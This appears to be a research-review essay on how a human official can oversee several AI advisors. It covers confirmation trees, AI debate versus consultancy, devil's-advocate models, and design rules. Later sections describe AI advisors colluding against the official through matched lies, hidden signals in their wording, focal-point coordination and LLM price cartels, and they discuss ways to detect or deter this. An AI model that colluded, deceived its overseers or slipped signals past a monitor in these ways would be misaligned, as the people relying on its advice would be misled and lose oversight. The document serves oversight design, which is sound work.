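Lu and colleagues showed people the advice immediately, while Tsuchiya and Baba had them answer first. *Beyond AI advice* argues for answering first and takes the idea further than usual. In its procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, one person and an AI model judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, another person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

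If h is the accuracy of each person, a is the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy of the tree = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the person, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI. With h and a both at 70%, the result is 78.4%. This equals the accuracy of a majority vote among three independent advisors, but the third advisor works only when the first two disagree, which here happens in 42% of cases.

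Now let the same person read the AI's advice and make the final decision. Let S be how often the person switches to right advice, and K how often the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice:

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)K + (1 − h)aS

Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct AI advice 34% of the time, and people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 80% of the time. If the person and the AI are each right 70% of the time, these rates give a final accuracy of 72.9%. That is 5.5 points lower than with the confirmation tree, in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The two rates would have to add up to 140% to match the tree, but they add up to 114%. For the three-advisor panels in the Japanese experiment, the sum was between 91% and 111%.

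The measured gap is similar. The researchers took more than 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake videos, and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree beat ordinary AI advice by 4.45 percentage points overall, and by 0.2 to 6.6 points in each of the ten sets. This was mainly because a tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, while people given the same advice accepted it in only 34%.

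Caution is warranted because nobody actually ran the procedure. Real tie-breakers might judge differently because they would know that a colleague and an AI model had disagreed. The tree also takes more human work, since 22% to 49% of cases need a tie-breaker, and some of the gain could come simply from asking another person.

The most important finding for safety is that the tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, though it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. Tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, since cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the tree is better than ordinary advice as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. An official who considers one collapsed crane worse than a dozen needless inspections might instead send an inspector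 to settle the disagreements.

The choice of tie-breaker also matters. With hotel reviews, where people could hardly tell real ones from fakes (51% accuracy), the tree did worse than AI advice with an explanation in three of seven comparisons. Elsewhere it did best when the tie-breaker was one of the more accurate people. An office with one experienced inspector and several juniors would do well to save the inspector for disputed reports.

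### Why an opinion of one's own can get in the way

There is also evidence for the opposite advice. In 2012, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel reported that people made better use of others' opinions when they had no prior opinion of their own. If the main effect of making a first estimate is that the official clings to it, it might be better not to make one.

Both findings can be true, because a first judgement does two things. It adds a piece of evidence that owes nothing to the advisors, and it makes the person who holds it a worse judge of everyone else's evidence. The calculation for the repair estimate separates the two effects. As before, the official is as accurate as each of three advisors, and the figures are percentages of the official's unaided error variance:

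| How the official uses the panel | Independent advisors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms no opinion and averages the three advisors | 33% | 73% |
| Forms an opinion first and gives the panel a weight of 0.39 | 42% | 48% |
| Records an opinion first, and a formula averages all four | 25% | 48% |

With independent advisors, the official without an opinion does better than the one who clings to one, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel would expect. But recording the opinion and letting a formula combine the four does better than either. The confirmation tree does something similar for verdicts. It keeps the first person's judgement but removes their power to overrule the AI.

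The official's own opinion is worth much more when the advisors are as alike as today's leading models, because it is the only one likely to contain different mistakes. Even a stubborn official does far better than one with no opinion, unless the official is much less accurate than the advisors. At a correlation of 0.6, an official who sticks to a first estimate does worse than one who has none once the official's error variance is more than about 1.7 times that of a single advisor. Someone estimating repair hours for a type of crane they have never seen could well be that inaccurate.

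The official has usually read the safety report and knows something about the site, so it makes sense to write down a verdict of "sound" or "unsound" before opening the advisors' answers. When the panel disagrees, a colleague who has read the report but not the advisors' answers is better placed than the official to decide who is right, because people in these experiments were poor at judging whether they or their advisors were wrong.

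## Whether people judge better after AI advisors have argued

People are poor at telling when a panel of AI advisors is wrong if the advisors have never replied to one another. Letting the advisors argue might help, because the person then hears objections as well as claims. Researchers have mostly tested this with adversarial debate before a human judge. In such a debate, one advisor would argue to the official that the safety report is sound, another would argue that it is unsound, and each would reply to the other.

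The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

In the early experiments, the people who argued had read a short story and the judges had not, so the judges depended on them for facts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write one argument for each of two answers, without replies. Reading both arguments did not help the judges choose the right answer.

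*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a better result a year later. Most of its debaters came from a university debating team. They argued over several rounds and could show the judge verified quotations, which revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage (78% after debate, 80% after consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

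*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debaters did help people. The experiment used the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another call to the model selected the most persuasive one. People were right 60% of the time with no advisor, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference. People's accuracy after a debate fell when weaker models argued.

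*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with AI models and extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped most judges do better than they did alone, but otherwise it made little or no difference. Judges did best when they were given the text, so an official who has time to read the safety report should read it rather than rely only on hearing two advisors argue about it.

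### Disputed claims and newer models

The official may well have a prior opinion about the contractor, unlike someone answering questions about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject where people do have prior opinions, using factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o made the arguments and cited scientific sources. People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in the debates and slipped from 61% to 60% in consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was 5 points higher, which could be due to chance.

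Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, but only compared with consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

The most recent large test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 507 people. The questions were about unfamiliar technologies, and the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In each debate, two copies of the model exchanged arguments of up to 100 words over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a consultant.

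| Who argued, and about what | Before or without advice | After one advisor | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, hidden story | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, unfamiliar technologies | 41% (debate), 51% (one advisor) | 49% | 58% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. Two other groups in the same experiment also read debates before discussing them, and accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one and from 50% to 54% in the other. The average gain across the three groups was about 10 points, and the group with the largest gain had started well below the others, which suggests that part of its gain was luck. The reported percentages imply about 92 people in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size,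 a 9-point gap in final accuracy would arise about one time in four even if debate and consultancy were equally good.

People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions and were right on 94% of those. With Claude Opus 4.5 and the unfamiliar technologies, people who were at least that confident were right only 74% of the time. An official could send an inspector whenever a debate leaves them unsure, but how reliable a confident verdict is depends heavily on the kind of question.

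### A fairer opponent for debate

Consultancy is a weak baseline for judging debate, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. In practice, an official's alternative to a debate is an advisor that argues for the answer it considers right.

Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how such an advisor would do. Across their consultancy sessions, people ended up right 83.9% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37.4% when it defended the wrong one. If q is the share of cases in which an advisor is right, and people respond to it as they did to the consultant, then:

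accuracy with one advisor = 83.9% × q + 37.4% × (1 − q)

When q is about 70%, this equals the 70.1% that people reached after debates. With an advisor that is right 90% of the time, people would be right 79% of the time, so debate would be the worse choice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives another reason for caution about any arrangement in which a person makes the final decision, because people who answered difficult factual questions with an AI assistant did worse than the AI did alone.

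The break-even point is probably somewhat higher than 70% in practice, because an advisor that picks its own answer tends to be wrong on the harder questions, where people are least able to notice. Kenton and colleagues saw this with AI judges, which found a consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen to defend the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate, judges did slightly worse than with a consultant when the model had chosen the right answer, but much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

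If debate were equally accurate on all of Rahman and colleagues' claims, it would lower accuracy by 14 points when the single advisor is right and raise it by 33 points when the advisor is wrong. An official who mainly fears approving an unsafe site on one advisor's word could accept lower average accuracy to reduce that risk.

### Is it the reply that helps?

Debate differs from consultancy in that it uses two advisors instead of one, assigns someone to defend each answer, and lets the advisors read and reply to each other. Only the last of these requires mutual visibility, so the relevant test compares two separate statements with two statements and replies.

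The closest test with human judges is *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges first saw an argument for each of two answers, with extracts from the story, and judged between them. They then saw a counter-argument to each, with further extracts, and judged again. For comparison, they answered other questions with the extracts alone. They could look at the story for a limited time and could abstain.

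When judges saw arguments, they chose the right answer 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% after them. When they saw only extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. After the researchers increased the reward for abstaining when unsure, accuracy rose between the two judgements by 4.1 points with arguments and 3.4 points without. The replies therefore changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.7 points. This is weak evidence that replies are useless, since only 16 judges took part, freelance writers wrote the replies, and the judges could partly check the story.

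AI judges have gained little from replies either. In the first round of Khan and colleagues' debates, each debater wrote without seeing the other's argument, so a one-round debate had no replies. AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change. These results suggest that much of the benefit of debate comes from having someone argue for each answer. The official could get that benefit by telling one advisor to argue for "sound" and another for "unsound", without letting either read the other's argument.

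People may still use replies better than AI models do. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' human judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had stopped after one round in 25% of the debates that ended in a mistake. This would be good evidence that replies help if judges stopped after one round less often when they were right, but a count of mistakes alone can't show whether they did.

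No recent experiment seems to test visibility directly, by having the same AI advisors advise people with and without first reading each other's advice. The debate experiments assign each side its answer, whereas the official's advisors choose their own and may agree.

Such a test would not be hard to design, but it would need to be large. The same advisors would answer the same questions and then write a second statement of the same length, either after reading the others' answers or after rereading only their own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in people's accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 independent judgements in each condition, compared with the 448 that Rahman and colleagues collected. At 11 minutes per judgement, as in their study, the two conditions together would take about 460 hours of participants' time.

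### How an argument can mislead

The case for debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They had AI models argue about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side relied on an early framing of the case, used fallacies, added jargon or wrote more. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

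The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show which trick caused the shift. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the experiment included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Speaking order seems to have mattered more. People chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong. Each story kept the same order throughout, so differences between the four stories may explain part of this. The stories were also hard, because the other side accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Even so, people who had read both sides and their rebuttals could barely tell who was right.

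**Unequal skill** between debaters can lead a judge to the wrong verdict even when neither uses tricks. Khan and colleagues reviewed every case that a person had decided wrongly. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had failed to answer its opponent properly. For example, an advisor might correctly argue that the safety report is unsound but never mention page 14. Persuasiveness itself was not the problem, since more persuasive models led AI judges to more right answers when copies of the same model debated each other. Greater persuasiveness reduced the number of right answers only when a lone consultant advised the judge.

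**Claims that the judge cannot check** make it easier for the wrong side to persuade. Khan and colleagues' debaters could mark quotations that a program had verified against the story. An AI judge did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote. It did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This may be because more careful readers were more likely to mention such evidence, but the official would still do well to look first at the documents each advisor cites.

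None of these experiments tested **a shared mistake**, because they always gave one side the right answer. In practice, all of an official's advisors may be wrong. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the simple model used earlier implies that all three are wrong on about 19% of reports. If they then discuss the report freely, none of them defends the right answer. Ordering one of them to argue the other side at least ensures that the official hears that answer. But if that advisor has mistaken a forged certificate for a real one, it may attack the report on weaker grounds and lose.

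Long transcripts are a clearer problem for AI judges than for people. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so they capped each transcript at 900 words. In the survey, 56% of the human judges found longer arguments easier to judge, and no experiment found that people judged worse because a debate was too long. But none of the experiments used a transcript as long as three advisors could produce about a full safety report.

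### An AI devil's advocate

If the official's advisors all agree, one of them can still play devil's advocate. Research on AI models in this role has mostly concerned groups of people making decisions together.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task with a hidden profile, in which a group has to pool facts held by different members to identify the best candidate. Without help, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the right candidate. With an AI model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate, 56.5% did. The model did not know which candidate was best, so it must have helped by improving the discussion. The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed. Prompting quiet members could account for much of the gain, since they may hold the missing facts.

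*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups that included a junior member. In interviews, a junior participant reported feeling less alone in disagreeing. Similarly, in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissenting advisor made people more willing to resist a majority. But participants in the 2025 study described the AI's effect on the group's decisions as subtle, and one doubted that it was worth the extra effort.

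Discussion after a debate has not helped much either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, small groups of people discussed the debate they had read, and their accuracy stayed at about 63%. Other participants discussed it with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the answers. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, an increase that could be due to chance.

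Unlike the members of these groups, the official decides alone, with no colleague who might have an unshared fact. A devil's advocate could help the official by pointing to page 14 when every other advisor has overlooked it. It could also talk the official out of a correct verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it at the end when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Nobody argued for the answer those people had started with, so an official who also reads the other advisors' reasons should be harder to mislead.

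## Advisors with aims of their own and the risk of collusion

So far, every advisor has tried to get the answer right. Now suppose the advisors gain when the official approves an unsafe site. The contractor may have supplied one of them, or their developers may have rewarded answers that please customers. An advisor has an aim of its own whenever its training or instructions push its answers towards something other than the truth.

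Three wrong verdicts of "sound" can then have four causes: a shared honest mistake, herding, explicit collusion (the advisors agreed on a lie) or tacit collusion (each arrived at the same lie without any contact). The official sees the same three answers each time, but two changes would help to separate the causes:

| Why the advisors agree | If they answer separately | If lying no longer benefits them |
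|---|---|---|
| Shared honest mistake | They still agree | They are still wrong |
| Herding | They often disagree | They still follow each other |
| Explicit collusion | They often disagree, unless they settled on the lie beforehand | They tell the truth |
| Tacit collusion | They still agree | They tell the truth |

An official therefore cannot tell tacit collusion from a shared mistake by separating the advisors. The official would have to change what the advisors stand to gain, which is difficult because an official rarely knows what that is.

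*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another form of collusion, in which agents hide signals in their wording, their choice of topics or the timing of their actions. Advisors who can read each other's answers could use such signals even if the official also reads every word.

### A game with two advisors

Two advisors report separately on the same site, with these payoffs:

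- Telling the truth pays 0.
- If both tell the same lie, nobody detects it and each gains 1.
- A lie that does not match the other advisor's report costs the liar 4.

Suppose there are ten possible lies, such as ten innocent explanations for the inspection date on page 14. If both advisors lie and each picks an explanation at random, they match 10% of the time:

expected payoff = 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5

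If they can talk first, they agree on one explanation and each gains 1. If they can't talk but their lies match with probability m, the payoff is:

expected payoff = m − 4(1 − m) = 5m − 4

This is positive only if m is above 80%, and that assumes each advisor is certain the other will lie. If the other lies only 90% of the time, the lies must match 89% of the time. An advisor that expects the other to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too, so honesty is stable in this game. Any lie that both advisors expect is also stable.

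If the official asks only for a verdict of "sound" or "unsound", there is only one false answer, so two advisors that both want to lie will always match. The official gets more protection by asking for details that liars would have to invent. If their inventions match on each detail 90% of the time, independently, they match on all of three details only 73% of the time, and lying is no longer worthwhile. Asking for details doesn't protect against omission, because two advisors that both leave out page 14 still match.

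Applying the penalty also requires finding out who lied. Honest advisors often disagree too, so disagreement does not prove a lie. If an inspector settles only half of the disagreements, the expected penalty for a mismatch falls from 4 to 2, and advisors gain on average from lying once their lies match more than 67% of the time.

Inspecting some sites on which the advisors agree is more powerful. If an inspector visits a random share s of these sites, and a lie that the inspector uncovers costs each advisor 4, then:

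payoff from an agreed lie = (1 − s) − 4s = 1 − 5s

Inspecting more than one in five makes the lie unprofitable, even if the advisors planned it together. These visits would also reveal honest mistakes that the whole panel shares. But an AI model that starts every session afresh carries no record of being caught into the next one, so the penalty has to work through retraining or the official's decision about which advisors to keep.

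### Matching without talking

People who cannot communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 20 AI models could do the same. They used multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. If n players answer and m₁, m₂ and so on of them choose each option, then:

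probability of a match = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

If nine of ten copies of a model prefer one lie and the tenth prefers another, two copies picked at random prefer the same lie (9 × 8) / (10 × 9) = 80% of the time. Copies therefore have to be nearly unanimous about which lie to tell before lying breaks even in the two-advisor game.

When told only to pick an option, the models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched substantially more often than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help and sometimes made coordination worse. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often reasoned at length and then chose whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. An official could likewise give each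 advisor the entries of the safety report in a different order.

These choices were harmless, so the results don't show how often copies would tell the same lie about a crane, but they make it seem unwise to assume that copies choose at random. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that language models asked for random numbers avoided certain values, even at settings meant to make their output more varied. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) links such biases to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Copies of one model share the same biases, so an official who consults three copies should assume that their lies could match.

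### When biased experts reveal the truth

Economists have studied how much a decision maker can learn from several biased experts. They often assume "cheap talk", meaning the experts can claim anything without penalty and nobody can check their claims.

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, assume two experts who know the truth perfectly but prefer a different decision from the one that is best for the decision maker. In the published version (2001), the decision maker consults them one after the other and never learns the whole truth from a single round. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and allowing rebuttal can reveal the whole truth. This supports letting advisors respond to each other when they favour opposite outcomes, but not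 when both favour approval.

The same two economists showed elsewhere that two perfectly informed experts can both tell the truth in equilibrium if they report simultaneously, because any mismatch reveals a lie, as in the two-advisor game. But the result depends on the experts never making honest mistakes, and AI advisors make many.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a more hopeful result for decisions with more than one dimension. The decision maker can typically learn the whole truth, however large the conflict of interest, if the experts report simultaneously, their losses grow with the square of the distance from the decision they want, and their biases do not lie along the same line.

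Suppose the official must decide how many hours of repairs to order and how long to close the site. Advisor A wants 30 more hours of repairs than necessary but has no bias about the closure. Advisor B wants the site closed for 30 hours longer than necessary but has no bias about the repairs. The official asks A only about the closure and B only about the repairs, so neither has a reason to lie.

This arrangement keeps these advisors honest only if they cannot talk to each other, because talking would let them make a deal. If both tell the truth, each has a loss of 30² = 900. If A adds 15 hours to the closure figure and B adds 15 hours to the repair figure, each has a loss of 15² + 15² = 450. Both advisors are better off, but the official gets two wrong numbers.

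There is also a case for letting advisors communicate. *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (Wolinsky, 2002) considers experts whose aims are similar to each other's but quite different from the decision maker's. If the experts can't communicate, and the decision maker can't commit in advance to a rule for using their reports, the decision maker learns nothing useful.

An example shows why communication between advisors could help. The site has three cranes, each with a 10% chance of being defective, and each advisor examines one. The official would close the site for one defective crane, but the advisors would close it only for two or more. An advisor that finds a defect knows that reporting it changes the outcome only if no other advisor reports one. In that case, the chance that another crane is defective is at most 19%, so an advisor that considers wrongly closing the site as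 bad as wrongly keeping it open stays quiet. The others reason the same way, so none of them reports a defect, even when two or more cranes are defective.

If the advisors share their findings and learn that two cranes are defective, they also want the site closed and will report the defects. The official then learns about the 2.8% of sites with at least two defective cranes, but not about the 24.3% with exactly one. The official could learn just as much without letting the advisors talk, by committing to close the site only if two of them separately report a defect. A report then matters only when another advisor has also found a defect, and in that case both want the site closed. But an official who has heard of one defective crane will find it hard to keep that commitment, and perhaps should not keep it.

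Checkable evidence is a better solution. In *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, Cabau and Li (2022) extend Wolinsky's model and find that experts may reveal everything if they can prove statements that favour the outcome they all want. So even when all the advisors want approval, the official can demand a certificate for each crane and treat a missing one as evidence against approval.

Not every private aim is harmful, and an advisor's wish to have its recommendations accepted is easier to put to use than a wish to see the site approved. *Motives and implementation* compares experts who care only about a good public decision with experts who also want the decision maker to accept their recommendations. Both groups have imperfect information. With the first group, every procedure has an equilibrium with a bad outcome. When experts also want acceptance, there is a procedure whose only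 equilibrium outcome is the best decision the evidence allows.

### Rewards for exposing a lie

Contracts can also make collusion unattractive. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed an employer who relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

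The two-advisor game shows how large such a reward must be. Suppose both advisors plan to tell the same lie, and the official offers a reward to whichever first proves it false. If the advisors can't compensate each other, any reward above 1 is enough, because an advisor who stays silent gets only 1.

If the advisors can compensate each other, the one that fears exposure would give up as much as 5 to keep the other quiet, because exposure would take it from gaining 1 to losing 4. Silence could then be worth 1 + 5 = 6 to the other, so the reward must be higher than 6. AI advisors have no obvious way to compensate each other directly, but they could trade favours over many reports. Fresh sessions and changing panels would make such trades harder.

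Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort extended this work in 1997 to colluders who keep secrets from each other, such as two firms that each know only their own costs. The colluders' side agreement has to give each of them a reason to be honest with the other, which can make collusion harder to arrange. Both models assume that side agreements are binding, but AI advisors would have to rely on repeated dealings or on similarity alone. An official who rewards an advisor for exposing another must also require evidence that can't be forged, or the reward will encourage false accusations.

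### High prices without a conversation

Most experiments on AI collusion concern prices. Sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms using Q-learning, which finds by trial and error the actions that bring the most reward over time, could reach prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. The algorithms also learned to punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods.

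Language models do not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents saw each other's past prices, could not exchange messages, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers compared. Under the prompt that stressed profit and did not mention undercutting, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents set higher prices. Prices were also above the competitive level with the newer GPT-5.2.

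Agents can also coordinate by dividing up markets, as LLM agents did for several goods in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts tuned for profit made the agents' coordination more stable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a field study of simpler pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% after algorithmic pricing arrived in markets with two or three competitors.

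How robust such coordination is depends on who takes part. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran pricing experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Patient agents had instructions to value future profits, and short-sighted ones cared only about the present:

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
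| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Different aims and unequal information weakened coordination, but different model sizes did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third agent raised prices further, so adding a third advisor to a panel of two may not be much of a safeguard.

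The information agents can see also seems to matter. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period from raw histories that included the rival's prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically. The two designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from hiding the rival's prices.

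Neither high prices nor matching verdicts prove collusion. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that sellers collude only if they punish a member who cheats. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how the rival behaves in the copy and in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, the rival may match the cut or stay at 1.81.

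Q-learning sellers responded to a forced price cut with cuts 1.3 times as large, and cheating was unprofitable. Of nine language models that worked from prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. Others reached high prices by following rules that ignored the market or by settling on particular numbers. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. One trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish cuts. One trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match the cuts. Both kinds could earn the same cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only the second kind could enforce them, and only in four of nine training runs.

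Keppo and colleagues would instead measure outcomes, arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever produces them and that nobody can reliably see what goes on inside a model. Their point about harm is fair, since an official who approves an unsafe site is no better off for learning that the advisors weren't enforcing a deal. The cause still affects the remedy, however, because cutting communication may break up a deal but won't remove a habit that the models share.

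The pricing results should worry an official most when advisors read each other's answers over hundreds of reports, because each advisor can then notice when another departs from a shared position and respond, as sellers do. Advisors that answer one question in a fresh session cannot do this. They could still tell matching lies, but only because they are similar.

### Can the official prevent collusion?

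Some writers on AI safety have assumed that highly capable AI systems would always join forces against the people they advise, which would make a panel of them pointless. The engineer Eric Drexler disputed this in 2022 and did so again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). On this view, collusion depends on conditions that designers can choose:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | The official's three advisors |
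|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Few |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Two liars suffice under majority rule, but not if every split leads to an inspection |
| Similar systems | Systems with different histories or opposed aims | Similar, if they are leading models |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | The official can restrict it |
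| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | The official can use fresh sessions |
| Shared knowledge of all this | No such knowledge | The official can avoid naming the other advisors |

Drexler adds that the conditions that disrupt collusion are often good practice anyway. Someone who wants reliable answers would have different systems propose answers and others criticise them. A single honest critic might expose a lie.

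Drexler argues only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding a panel that colludes would not refute the argument. For the same reason, the argument gives an official no assurance that a particular panel will avoid collusion.

Critics reply that if many systems far more intelligent than people could all gain by cooperating, it would be rash to assume that people can stop them, because the systems might find a way to cooperate that no designer had thought of. This argument is hard to test and has little bearing on today's models, but it is a reason not to rely on the table for much more capable ones.

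A more practical objection is that the advisors may be too similar. Copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other, and even different models learn from much the same text. Suppose each advisor would join in a lie half of the time. If they decide independently, at least two of the three join in 50% of cases but all three in only 12.5%, so inspecting every disagreement prevents most lies that have majority support. All of ten advisors would join only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that all the advisors would make the same choice on 60% of reports and decide independently on the rest. Adding seven advisors to the original three then reduces the share of cases in which all of them join only from 35% to 30%.

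Drexler proposes counting copies as a single source and giving systems different roles and information. This would help only if the advisors' aims differ, which is hard for the official to confirm.

Critics also doubt that anyone can keep AI systems apart when they work over the internet. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other. The official therefore has to check for shared files, shared memory and common web access, since advisors can use these to leave each other messages even in a system designed to separate them.

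## Design rules for oversight with several models

An official who consults several AI models can usually decide what each model reads, when it reads it, and what appears on the screen. The eight rules below cover those choices. Some have much better evidence than others, and most have a condition under which the official should change or drop them.

### Before the advisors confer

**The system should record each advisor's private first answer,** because one exchange can remove nearly all disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the models were unanimous 39.5% of the time at first. After they had read each other's verdicts and reasons once, they were unanimous 95.2% of the time, but the majority's accuracy rose only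 from 91.8% to 92.4%. The majority made 24 mistakes at first, 16 of them on split votes. After three rounds it made 22, all on unanimous votes.

The official should save the first answer, before any reconsideration. In Shu's test, asking the models to reconsider without showing them the others' answers produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. The copies that Batra and colleagues tested stayed divided far more often when they reconsidered alone, so the effect varies between models.

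Strong evidence from both people and AI models supports this rule, and saving the answers takes almost no effort. If the advisors lacked an important document when they first answered, those answers lose their value, and the official should supply the document and ask again in fresh sessions.

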